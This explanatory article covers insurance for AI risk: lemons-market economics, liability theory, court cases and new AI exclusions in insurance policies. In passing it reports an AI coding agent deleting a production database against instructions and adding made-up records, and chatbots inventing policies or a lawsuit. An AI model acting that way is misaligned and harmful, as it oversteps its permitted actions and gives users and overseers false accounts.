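# Insurance for AI risk, and whether premiums can reward safety that customers cannot see

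## Hidden safety and what an insurer adds

AI insurance covers businesses for losses caused by the AI systems they sell or use, such as when a chatbot gives a customer false advice or a coding agent deletes a company's records. A few specialist firms now sell policies written for AI, while many established insurers are removing AI from their ordinary business policies. People who work on AI safety follow this market because insurers lose money when the systems they cover fail. Insurers therefore have a reason to check what customers can't check for themselves, and to charge careful firms lower premiums. People disagree about whether insurers will do this.

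A bank might want an AI agent to answer its customers' calls. An AI agent is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. Two vendors demonstrate their products, and both agents are quick, polite and correct. One vendor has built a filter that checks each answer before the caller hears it, paid testers to try to trick the agent into giving bad advice, and set the agent up to pass difficult calls to a person. The other vendor has done none of this, but the bank cannot tell that from the demonstrations.

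*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of voice agents to show that systems that look alike can carry very different risks. It also cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of about the same age and ability. The results varied dramatically between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, and so has a stake in the subject. The co-authors include staff of insurers, AI companies and universities.

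A trial period wouldn't help the bank much. Suppose the careless vendor's agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 calls and the careful vendor's once in a million. In a trial of 500 calls, the bank has about one chance in 200 of seeing even the worse agent make one. But over two million calls a year, it should expect about twenty serious errors from the careless vendor's agent and two from the careful vendor's.

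### Why the safer vendor may earn nothing

The standard economic account of markets like this comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which pointed out that good and bad used cars must sell at the same price because buyers can't tell them apart. In a dollar version of his example, cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so both sides could gain from every sale. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars among these leave the market too, and the average value to a buyer falls to about $560. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

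Vendors do sell AI agents, so the extreme result hasn't happened, but the milder version matters here. If the bank can't see the filter, the tests or the human backup, it won't pay extra for them, so the careful vendor has higher costs but can't charge more. Akerlof observed that the returns to good quality in such a market go mainly to the whole group of sellers. The careful vendor slightly improves the reputation of AI agents in general, and its careless rival shares the benefit.

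The problem is worse for AI than for used cars. A car's owner has driven it and knows how it runs, but an AI vendor may not know how its own agent behaves under an attack nobody has tried, even though it knows which tests it ran.

In theory, a careful vendor should publish its test results. If quality is easy to verify and publishing costs nothing, the best seller publishes, then the second best does so to avoid looking average, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on this argument and finds that in practice the process often stops partway, because sellers publish the flattering facts and withhold the rest.

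The public record on AI agents looks much like that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. It found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The index didn't test the agents, so some vendors may have done good safety work without publishing it, but buyers can't tell this from the public record.

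More disclosure would help, up to a point. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could do each task themselves or hand it to an AI system they picked from a pool of ten, some of them bad. Participants avoided bad systems much more often when they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. The benefit shrank when most of the pool was bad. Even participants who saw both accuracy and data quality handed over only about 58% of their decisions, to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around a fifth of what they could have earned. These scores measured ordinary quality, which is easier to judge than the chance of a rare disaster. People used these simple scores unevenly, so a bank's purchasing department may also struggle to use a 200-page safety report.

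Akerlof listed some institutions that arise to deal with the problem, including brand names, licences and guarantees. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, so it is expensive for a seller of bad goods to offer. AI companies already offer guarantees. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout and two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist. But a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't credibly promise to pay a $20 million claim, so smaller vendors have bought insurance to back comparable promises.

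### How insurance works

Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand firms each run a customer-service agent, and each has a one in a hundred chance of a $500,000 loss in a given year. The expected loss is the size of the loss times its probability, or $5,000 per firm, though any one firm loses either nothing or $500,000. An insurer that covers all thousand can expect about ten losses a year, and between four and sixteen in most years, so its total bill is far steadier than any one firm's. Pooling risks this way works only if the losses are mostly independent. They may not be, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in this market run on three families of models.

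The premium is the price each firm pays for its policy. In this example it might be $7,000, with $5,000 going towards claims and the rest towards staff, profit and the capital that the insurer must hold against a bad year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a court orders a firm to pay $3 million and the limit is $1 million, the firm must pay the other $2 million itself. A deductible is the part of a loss that the firm pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $25,000, the firm pays the first $25,000 of a $100,000 loss and the insurer pays the other $75,000. Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. The insurer here might pay the first $8 million of a year's claims itself and buy reinsurance for the next $10 million.

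Moral hazard arises when a firm has less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. A firm that pays someone to review risky answers overnight may stop after it buys a policy, since the insurer will pay for most of what goes wrong. Insurers counter this partly with deductibles, which leave the firm to pay part of each loss.

Insurers also face adverse selection, in which riskier firms tend to buy cover priced for the average firm while safer ones stay away. Say half of the thousand firms are careful, with an expected loss of $2,000, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $8,000. The average is still $5,000 and the premium still $7,000. Many careful firms will decide this is a bad deal and leave. If four in five of them go, the remaining firms cost the insurer an average of $7,000 each, which leaves nothing from the premium for staff or capital. The insurer then raises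 the premium, and more careful firms leave.

The insurer here is in the same position as the buyer of a used car, and insurance was the first application that Akerlof discussed. He used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance before Medicare. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, against 31% of those over 65. So an insurer starts with no better view of an AI agent than the bank has, but it has a reason to pay for a closer look and can spread the cost over many policies.

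### Who can lose, and who can buy cover

Several firms usually help provide the voice agent on the bank's telephone line. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trained the general-purpose model. The vendor built the agent on that model; Trout and colleagues give the coding company Cursor and the voice company ElevenLabs as examples of such vendors. The bank, which uses the agent, is the deployer. The bank's customer, who has no contract with the vendor or the developer, is the third party who may be harmed.

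Each of the three businesses can buy insurance, and they need two kinds. First-party insurance covers a firm's own losses. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to change nothing, and added about 4,000 made-up records. A company that loses its data this way bears the cost whether or not anyone sues. Liability insurance covers what a firm owes to other people. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, a customer relied on it, and the airline had to honour the discount.

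First-party and liability insurance create different incentives for safety. A first-party insurer pays whenever the harm happens, while a liability insurer pays only if the policyholder is legally liable for it. If nobody can prove who was at fault for an accident, neither the firm nor its liability insurer has much reason to prevent the next one.

An auditor may also examine the agent for the vendor, the bank or the insurer. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom offer some kind of AI assurance, but few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation body. They argue that the problem is incentives, since an auditor who passes a bad system loses some reputation, while an insurer who covers one pays the claims. An insurer that relies on audits therefore has good reason to find out which auditors are competent.

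### The hypothesis

Put together, these pieces make a claim about how insurance could reward safety that customers can't see:

1. A vendor applies for cover, either to protect itself or because a customer won't sign without it.
2. The insurer inspects the agent and the way the vendor runs it.
3. The insurer sets its price and terms by what it finds, or turns the vendor down.
4. The vendor compares the cost of better safeguards with what they would save it in premiums, or win it in contracts.
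5. If the sums come out right, the vendor does the work and fewer people get hurt.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, explains why an insurer would make this effort. Safer policyholders file fewer claims, and lower risk allows lower premiums, which attract more customers. The research behind the piece predates Trout's job at AIUC. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers a version of the idea, proposing that insurers price systems partly by how independently they act. Highly independent systems in sensitive fields would cost more to insure unless their makers added safety mechanisms.

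The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff have argued that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Another objection is that insurers' safety work merely repairs the moral hazard that insurance created. Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger, but replies that insurance can still reduce harm where firms already had too little reason to be careful. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner has no reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Trout argues that AI companies racing for market share are like the homeowner. That seems right about the incentives, but it doesn't establish that an insurer would know which safeguards to ask for.

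It also matters which signal the vendor receives, because an insurer can send three.

People usually expect insurers to reward safety through the premium. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives an example from commercial property, where owners responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and negotiating better rates. Some also accepted higher deductibles, which lowers the premium without making any building safer. A roof is also easy to inspect. Insurers may similarly come to consider human oversight of AI agents when they set premiums. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that underwriting and pricing could change as agents carry out transactions on their own and human safeguards lose their effect.

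A discount may be too small, though. In the example above, if premiums were based on each firm's own risk, a careless firm would pay about $11,200 and a careful one about $2,800. No vendor will spend $60,000 a year on a filter and human reviewers to save $8,400. If the insurer can't see the filter and charges by the number of calls, the vendor saves nothing by installing it. Trout points out that even this crude premium makes heavy use more expensive, but it rewards a firm for cutting use rather than for improving safety.

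Conditions of cover can be much stronger. The insurer covers the agent only if the filter is on and a person handles certain calls, and it may refuse to pay a claim if the vendor switched the filter off in March. The vendor then has to weigh the $60,000 against the whole value of being insured. If a contract worth $400,000 in profit depends on proof of insurance, the filter pays for itself several times over. However, a vendor that meets the minimum set by the conditions gains nothing by going further unless the premium also falls.

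Refusing coverage is the bluntest of the three, and it works only on a firm that needs the policy. A small vendor whose customers require insurance can't ignore a refusal unless a less strict insurer will cover it. A company rich enough to pay its own claims can go on as before.

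## Which harms come back to a firm as legal claims

A liability insurer pays only when its policyholder is legally liable, so even if it could see all of a vendor's safeguards, it would reward only those that prevent claims.

A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm from 4% to 2% saves the public an average of $20,000 a year. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, the safeguard saves the vendor's insurer $4,000 a year in damages, plus some legal fees. A premium based on expected claims can't fall by much more than that.

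### What a court has to see

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory of how liability affects the care people take. His survey *Liability for Accidents* (2008) starts with two rules. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the court requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

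In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. The best level of care minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm pays both parts of that sum, so it picks the best level. Under negligence, the court requires that same level, and the firm meets it because it then owes no damages.

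Negligence and strict liability treat hard-to-see precautions very differently. A court applying negligence must decide how much care the firm should have taken and how much it took, while a court applying strict liability needs to establish only that the firm caused the harm. If judges don't know to ask for a precaution, taking it won't lower a firm's liability under negligence, but it will under strict liability by preventing accidents. Shavell gives research and development as an example of a precaution that is hard to include in a negligence standard. A court might fault a vendor for leaving out a filter that its competitors all use, but it is unlikely to fault the vendor for failing to invent a better one.

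A negligence rule also leaves victims with some of the losses. The careful vendor in the earlier example still makes about two serious errors in two million calls. If a court thinks the vendor was careful enough, the callers bear those losses. Under strict liability the vendor pays for them, which gives it a reason to improve the agent further or use it for fewer calls.

Product liability covers harm from defective products. Shavell points out that if customers understood a product's risks, they would pay less for a dangerous one, so the maker would have a reason to fix it even without lawsuits. Liability is useful when customers don't understand the risks, as with the bank and its voice agents. American law often describes product liability as strict, but in disputes over a product's design, courts commonly ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is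 much of what they would ask in a negligence case.

### Insurance and firms that cannot pay

An insured firm responds to the terms of its policy as well as to the threat of a lawsuit. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compares what happens when insurers can and can't observe care. If they can, and premiums equal expected claims, a firm that dislikes risk buys full cover for *p(x)h*. It then minimises care plus premium, the same sum as before, so it takes the right amount of care. If insurers can't observe care, full cover would leave the firm no reason to take any. Firms in that position typically buy partial cover and take too little care.

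Shavell still concluded that selling liability insurance makes society better off. Firms gain from it, and in his basic model victims receive full compensation whether or not the firm is insured.

That argument needs changing when a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. Such a firm is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A judgment for $100,000 costs that person no more than one for $30,000.

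Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and spending $60,000 on a filter and human reviewers would halve that chance. The spending would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth it for society. But a vendor with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, so the same spending would reduce its own expected loss by just $20,000. Under strict liability, an uninsured vendor would need more than $6 million in assets before the safeguards saved it more than they cost.

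A negligence rule gives the vendor a stronger reason to take precautions. If the court treats the filter and reviewers as sufficient care, a vendor that has them owes nothing after an accident. Spending $60,000 on them then removes the whole 2% risk of losing everything, which is worthwhile for any vendor with more than $3 million. Shavell proves a general version of this result, but it depends on courts recognising good care, which they may not do with a technology this new.

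A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the vendor with $2 million, the share would be 80%. In Shavell's model, firms that dislike risk buy no cover if their assets are below a certain level, and firms indifferent to risk never buy it. Nobody buys it under a perfectly predictable negligence rule, because careful firms are never liable. Some firms do buy it when they are uncertain what courts will decide.

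Governments could make firms buy full cover, as many do for drivers. If the insurer can see the vendor's safeguards, its fair premium falls from $200,000 to $100,000 when the vendor installs them, so the vendor spends the $60,000. If the insurer can't see them, the premium is the same either way and the vendor keeps its money. Compulsory cover could then make matters worse, since an uninsured vendor would at least have its own assets at stake. In Shavell's example of a power company with a nuclear plant, an insurer can check whether the company has installed a safety device more easily than how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer can probably confirm that a filter is switched on, but will find it much harder to judge whether managers would delay a launch over a worrying test result.

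In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, and calls the reduction that remains after moral hazard a net regulatory effect. Judgment-proofness is also relevant to this argument because it is another reason uninsured firms take too little care. Trout adds that competitors benefit from a firm's safety research without paying for it.

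### What the first cases tell an insurer

To price a liability policy, an insurer needs to know how often courts hold firms liable and how much those firms have to pay. Insurers have little of this information for AI so far.

The Air Canada chatbot case ended in a decision against the airline, but the award was small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

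Rivers decided the case under a form of negligence. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had little evidence to work with because the airline didn't tell him what kind of chatbot it was. He didn't say how much testing would have been enough. An insurer can learn from the decision that blaming the chatbot won't work, but almost nothing about which safeguards would help in court. A loss of this size is also far below a $25,000 deductible, so the airline would pay all of it.

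False statements about a business can cost much more. In September 2024 employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, found that Google's AI summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to the company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Google cited four sources for its main statement, and none supported it. The company claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone, and three months later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

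The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as stronger than earlier ones of its kind, because the company seems not to be a public figure and can point to customers it lost, including one that cancelled a $150,000 contract. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

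In July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a second libel suit against Google, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, and kept doing so after he first warned the company in December 2023. In Delaware, a claim need only be conceivable to survive a motion to dismiss, and Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he will have to show that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. His warnings could therefore matter a great deal, as could a company's system for correcting reported errors, which an insurer can check fairly easily.

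A Munich court has gone further and ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in an AI summary and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. The judges rejected its argument that users could check the linked sources themselves, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Air Canada had made a similar argument, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

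The largest group of injury cases involves chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies were also settling cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings contained no admission of liability, as Fortune (2026) noted, and disclosed no terms, so insurers that had no part in the settlements don't learn how much the claims settled for.

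OpenAI faces many more legal claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued it in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. One of their main arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), is that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A lawsuit that makes this kind of argument can reveal a hidden precaution that a company could have taken but didn't. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

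California has grouped a dozen such cases before one San Francisco court. Of the eight described in the motion to combine them, five are wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April a judge let the federal case continue alongside a state case about the mother's death, according to the Daily Journal (2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

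State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight such suits on 14 October, after one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they weren't. If they win, false safety claims that customers can't check will cost companies more, and a careful company's claims may become more believable. Whether an insurer would cover the losses from such a suit depends on the wording of the policy.

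### New laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union is about to make some AI claims easier to bring. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A maker can also be liable for defects it introduces in later updates. These changes should make harm more likely to lead to a claim, and so make preventing it more valuable to the firm.

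Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, so Wolf River Electric couldn't use it to recover lost sales. A maker generally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this defence. The defence weakens makers' incentive to look for unknown dangers.

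A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who still had to prove fault. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

In the United States, liability for AI harms depends heavily on the state. California passed two relevant laws in 2025. AB 316 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, much as Air Canada tried to do. SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot operators who break its safety rules, for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A fixed sum like this can make a small harm worth suing over. At the federal level, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects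 websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection is harder to claim when the company's own model wrote the text.

### Harms that premiums miss

Many harms are too small for anyone to sue over. Suppose a bank's voice agent misquotes a fee and costs each of 100,000 callers $40. The total harm is $4 million, but no caller will hire a lawyer to recover $40. Shavell shows that a firm may decline to prevent a harm even when prevention would cost a hundredth as much, because victims won't sue over a harm smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Class actions help by combining small claims, and the new cases against OpenAI include a proposed class action over children's data. The states also mention damage to users' critical thinking, but it is hard to see how a court would put a price on that.

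For other harms, the victim can't prove the cause. Shavell gives the example of a polluting factory, which should pay for the cancers it caused but not for those with other causes. The Raine case raises the same difficulty, since OpenAI says Raine had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT. A firm should pay only for the harms it caused, because if it had to pay for every suicide among its users, it would be paying for many deaths it couldn't have prevented. But if courts can't tell which deaths a chatbot caused, the company may pay for too few of them, and its insurer will then undervalue safety measures that would have prevented the rest.

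A near miss produces no claim. If an AI agent tries to wire $5 million to a fraudster and a clerk happens to stop it, nobody has lost anything. The insurer might still raise the premium if it hears about the attempt, since the attempt could predict a later claim, so the vendor has a reason not to mention it.

These gaps can also lead firms to make harm harder to prove instead of preventing it, because that may be cheaper. Trout notes that critics have found cases of insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Avoiding liability this way lowers the insurer's costs just as a real safeguard would.

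### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

The most serious gap in liability concerns the largest disasters. After a trillion-dollar catastrophe, even the richest AI developer would be unable to pay the damages, and the courts might not be working. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. The developer would then pay for risking the larger disaster, even though it didn't happen.

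The economic logic resembles a rule in Shavell's survey. If a firm has to pay for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, damages should equal the harm divided by *q*. A firm that has to pay one time in five should pay five times the harm, so that its expected payment equals the harm.

Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a one in ten chance that the same flaw first causes a minor harm, such as deceiving a customer out of $200,000. A court would have to award about $1 billion in the minor case to make the developer face the full $100 million when it decides whether to release the model. Better testing that halved both risks would then save the developer about $50 million in expected damages.

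The obvious difficulty is estimating the probability of catastrophe, given here as one in 10,000. Two qualified experts could differ by a factor of a thousand, and the award would range from $1 million to $1 billion depending on which one the jury believed. Developers and insurers need to predict an award before it can affect their decisions, and they couldn't predict this one. That problem remains even though a defender of the proposal can fairly answer that awarding only ordinary damages amounts to estimating the catastrophic risk at zero, which is surely too low.

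American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's would require neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and a $1 billion award for a $200,000 loss would be 5,000 times the loss. There is some precedent for counting potential harm, since in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

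Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insuring against punitive damages, and where it does, the premium can't reflect them. A rich developer would still have reason to fear the award, but a start-up with $2 million would lose no more from a $1 billion judgment than from one for $2 million. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance that covers these damages, which would mean lifting the bans.

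The proposal might also discourage developers from looking for danger. The award depends on showing that a small accident revealed a large risk, and the best evidence would often be the developer's own tests. To counter this, courts could count missing tests against the company, and an insurer could insist on seeing the results before offering cover. Even then, somebody has to be hurt enough to sue, so there is no claim if the clerk stops the $5 million transfer.

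## How insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies

When someone has a good legal claim against a firm, the wording of the firm's insurance policies determines whether an insurer pays. Insurers wrote much of that wording before businesses used chatbots, so it doesn't mention AI. If a policy covers a kind of harm and has no clause about AI, it will usually cover that harm when an AI system causes it, which is known as silent coverage.

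### One error, four policies

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot mixes up two customers' records and tells one of them to take the other's dose. If the customer falls ill, this could lead to a claim for bodily injury under the pharmacy's general liability policy, or for bad advice under its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. The reply also revealed another person's prescriptions, so the cyber policy might pay for the privacy breach. If shareholders then sue the directors for calling the chatbot safe, that claim would go to the directors' and officers' policy.

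Which policy pays may depend on how the victim's lawyers describe the error, a problem that the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls "classification risk". The insurer Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers that a chatbot leaking personal information is still a cyber or privacy incident, and that made-up advice may still be a professional liability loss.

Insurers have several reasons to dislike this arrangement. If the pharmacy adds a chatbot halfway through the year, its general liability insurer takes on a new risk for no extra premium and may never hear about it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also cites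 a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collect little data about clients' AI use and often can't tell whether a client uses AI at all.

The size of a typical loss is also hard to estimate. CSIS compares Air Canada's C$812 loss with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. One fault can also cause many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of faulty goods and lead to thousands of identical claims.

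Even the type of loss can be unclear. Cyber policies often cover damage from unauthorised access, but an AI agent that deletes a company's data may be using access the company gave it. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that such cases have raised doubts about whether existing policies cover the disruption.

So far, insurers seem to be reacting more to the claims they expect than to those they have already received. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told analysts in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers often cite a 978% rise in US lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025, a figure from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Growth from a tiny base can look dramatic.

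### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a law firm's estimate that about 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements (policy amendments) that exclude generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written its own, much broader exclusion.

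| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
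| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Almost any claim connected with AI |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. A shop with CG 40 48 on its policy could lose cover if its chatbot falsely told customers that a rival was a fraud, but would keep it if the chatbot's advice led someone to mix dangerous chemicals. CG 40 47 would remove cover in both cases. Products and completed operations cover is for harm caused by goods a firm has sold or work it has finished.

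The ISO forms would have made little difference to a case like Air Canada's, because general liability policies don't usually cover advice that only costs a customer money. Berkley's exclusion, by contrast, specifically mentions promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

The ISO forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code (full wording in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Lyons's vision system may fall outside this definition because sorting good parts from bad isn't obviously creating content, but an insurer could argue that each verdict is a "response".

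Berkley's definition would almost certainly include the vision system. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That could include a spam filter or the software a bank has used for years to score loan applications. In National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a law firm doubts that the brokers, claims staff and judges who have to apply the definition will agree on what it means.

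Berkley's exclusion also applies to AI used "by any person or entity", not just the policyholder. Suppose a criminal clones a chief executive's voice and persuades an employee to send $5 million abroad. If shareholders sue the directors for having no defence against such fraud, the insurer could refuse to pay, even if the company used no AI itself. The exclusion also lists claims over inadequate AI training and policies, so a board loses the same cover however good the company's training is.

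Insurers can also cut cover less visibly. Fenwick warns that they may narrow a definition in the main policy without adding a labelled AI exclusion. CSIS describes insurers that still cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy limit.

### Filed, approved and attached

American insurers generally file new forms with state regulators, and some states let them use a form unless the regulator objects within a set time. An insurer may get a form approved and never attach it to a policy.

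The marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. The same insurer can appear once for each state where it files, so the number of companies is far smaller. CSIS puts it at more than 60.

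A record in force means that an insurer may use the form in that state, but it does not show how many policies there include the form, if any. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites the same 2,369 records, but the title wrongly equates filings with commercial general liability (CGL) policies.

Regulators have rarely refused insurers' requests to exclude AI. The news site The Information reported in April that states had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, includes figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings. Insuraviews gave an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1% at about the same time. The approval rates may differ because some filings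 were still pending or because the two sources counted different groups of insurers. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

There seems to be no public count of policies that carry the exclusions. John Farley of the broker Gallagher said in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them. In July Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it.

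Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might attach only to its riskiest clients' policies. An insurer that adds the exclusion to every policy could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Before the forms came out, a co-founder of Testudo predicted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo stood to gain if they did, and the forecast looks much too high.

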